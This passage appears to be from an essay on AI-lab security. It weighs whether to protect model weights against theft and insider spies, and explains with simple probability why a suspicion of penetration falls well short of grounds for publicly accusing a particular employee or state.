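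Whether to secure the model weights depends mainly on the chance of a future theft, so two people who disagree about whether China got in last year can still agree to do it. The claim that spies are already inside matters more for choosing among precautions. If it is probably true, the lab should spend more on searching its own networks and reviewing who has access, because stronger defenses against outsiders won't stop someone who is already inside.

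In 2024, former national security adviser Susan Rice made a similar argument about the dangers of AI in general. The Star quotes her as saying that worst-case scenarios deserve serious attention even if they are "relatively low-probability", provided their impact would be high. This doesn't justify every precaution. Closed buildings and strict access limits slow down honest researchers, and a lab could spend heavily on a threat that a cheaper measure would have stopped.

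Waiting for proof would also delay security work. RAND argued in 2024 that if AI advanced quickly, labs would need to start investing in the security of their weights immediately. Of the 27 people in Dean's Berkeley poll, 15 disagreed that a lab could reach RAND's strictest level of security within six months, even if the government made it the top defence priority and spent over $100 billion. A lab that started this work only after a confirmed theft would probably remain exposed for a long time.

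Accusing a particular person requires far stronger evidence than believing that a lab has been penetrated. Suppose a forecaster is 66% sure that there is one spy among 3,000 employees at the three labs. With no other information, the chance that any particular employee is the spy is about 0.02%. A suspicious detail that is ten times as likely for a spy as for an honest colleague raises this to only about 0.2%, or one in 450. That might justify discreetly checking the person's download records, but not telling colleagues or reporters.

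A government can accuse another state of hacking, and respond to it, without identifying the individual hackers. But a mistaken accusation can bring sanctions and retaliation, and it makes the next accusation easier to dismiss. A 66% estimate built on guesses is a good reason for a lab to check its logs and for the FBI to offer help, but publicly claiming on that basis that China has an agent at OpenAI would be reckless.
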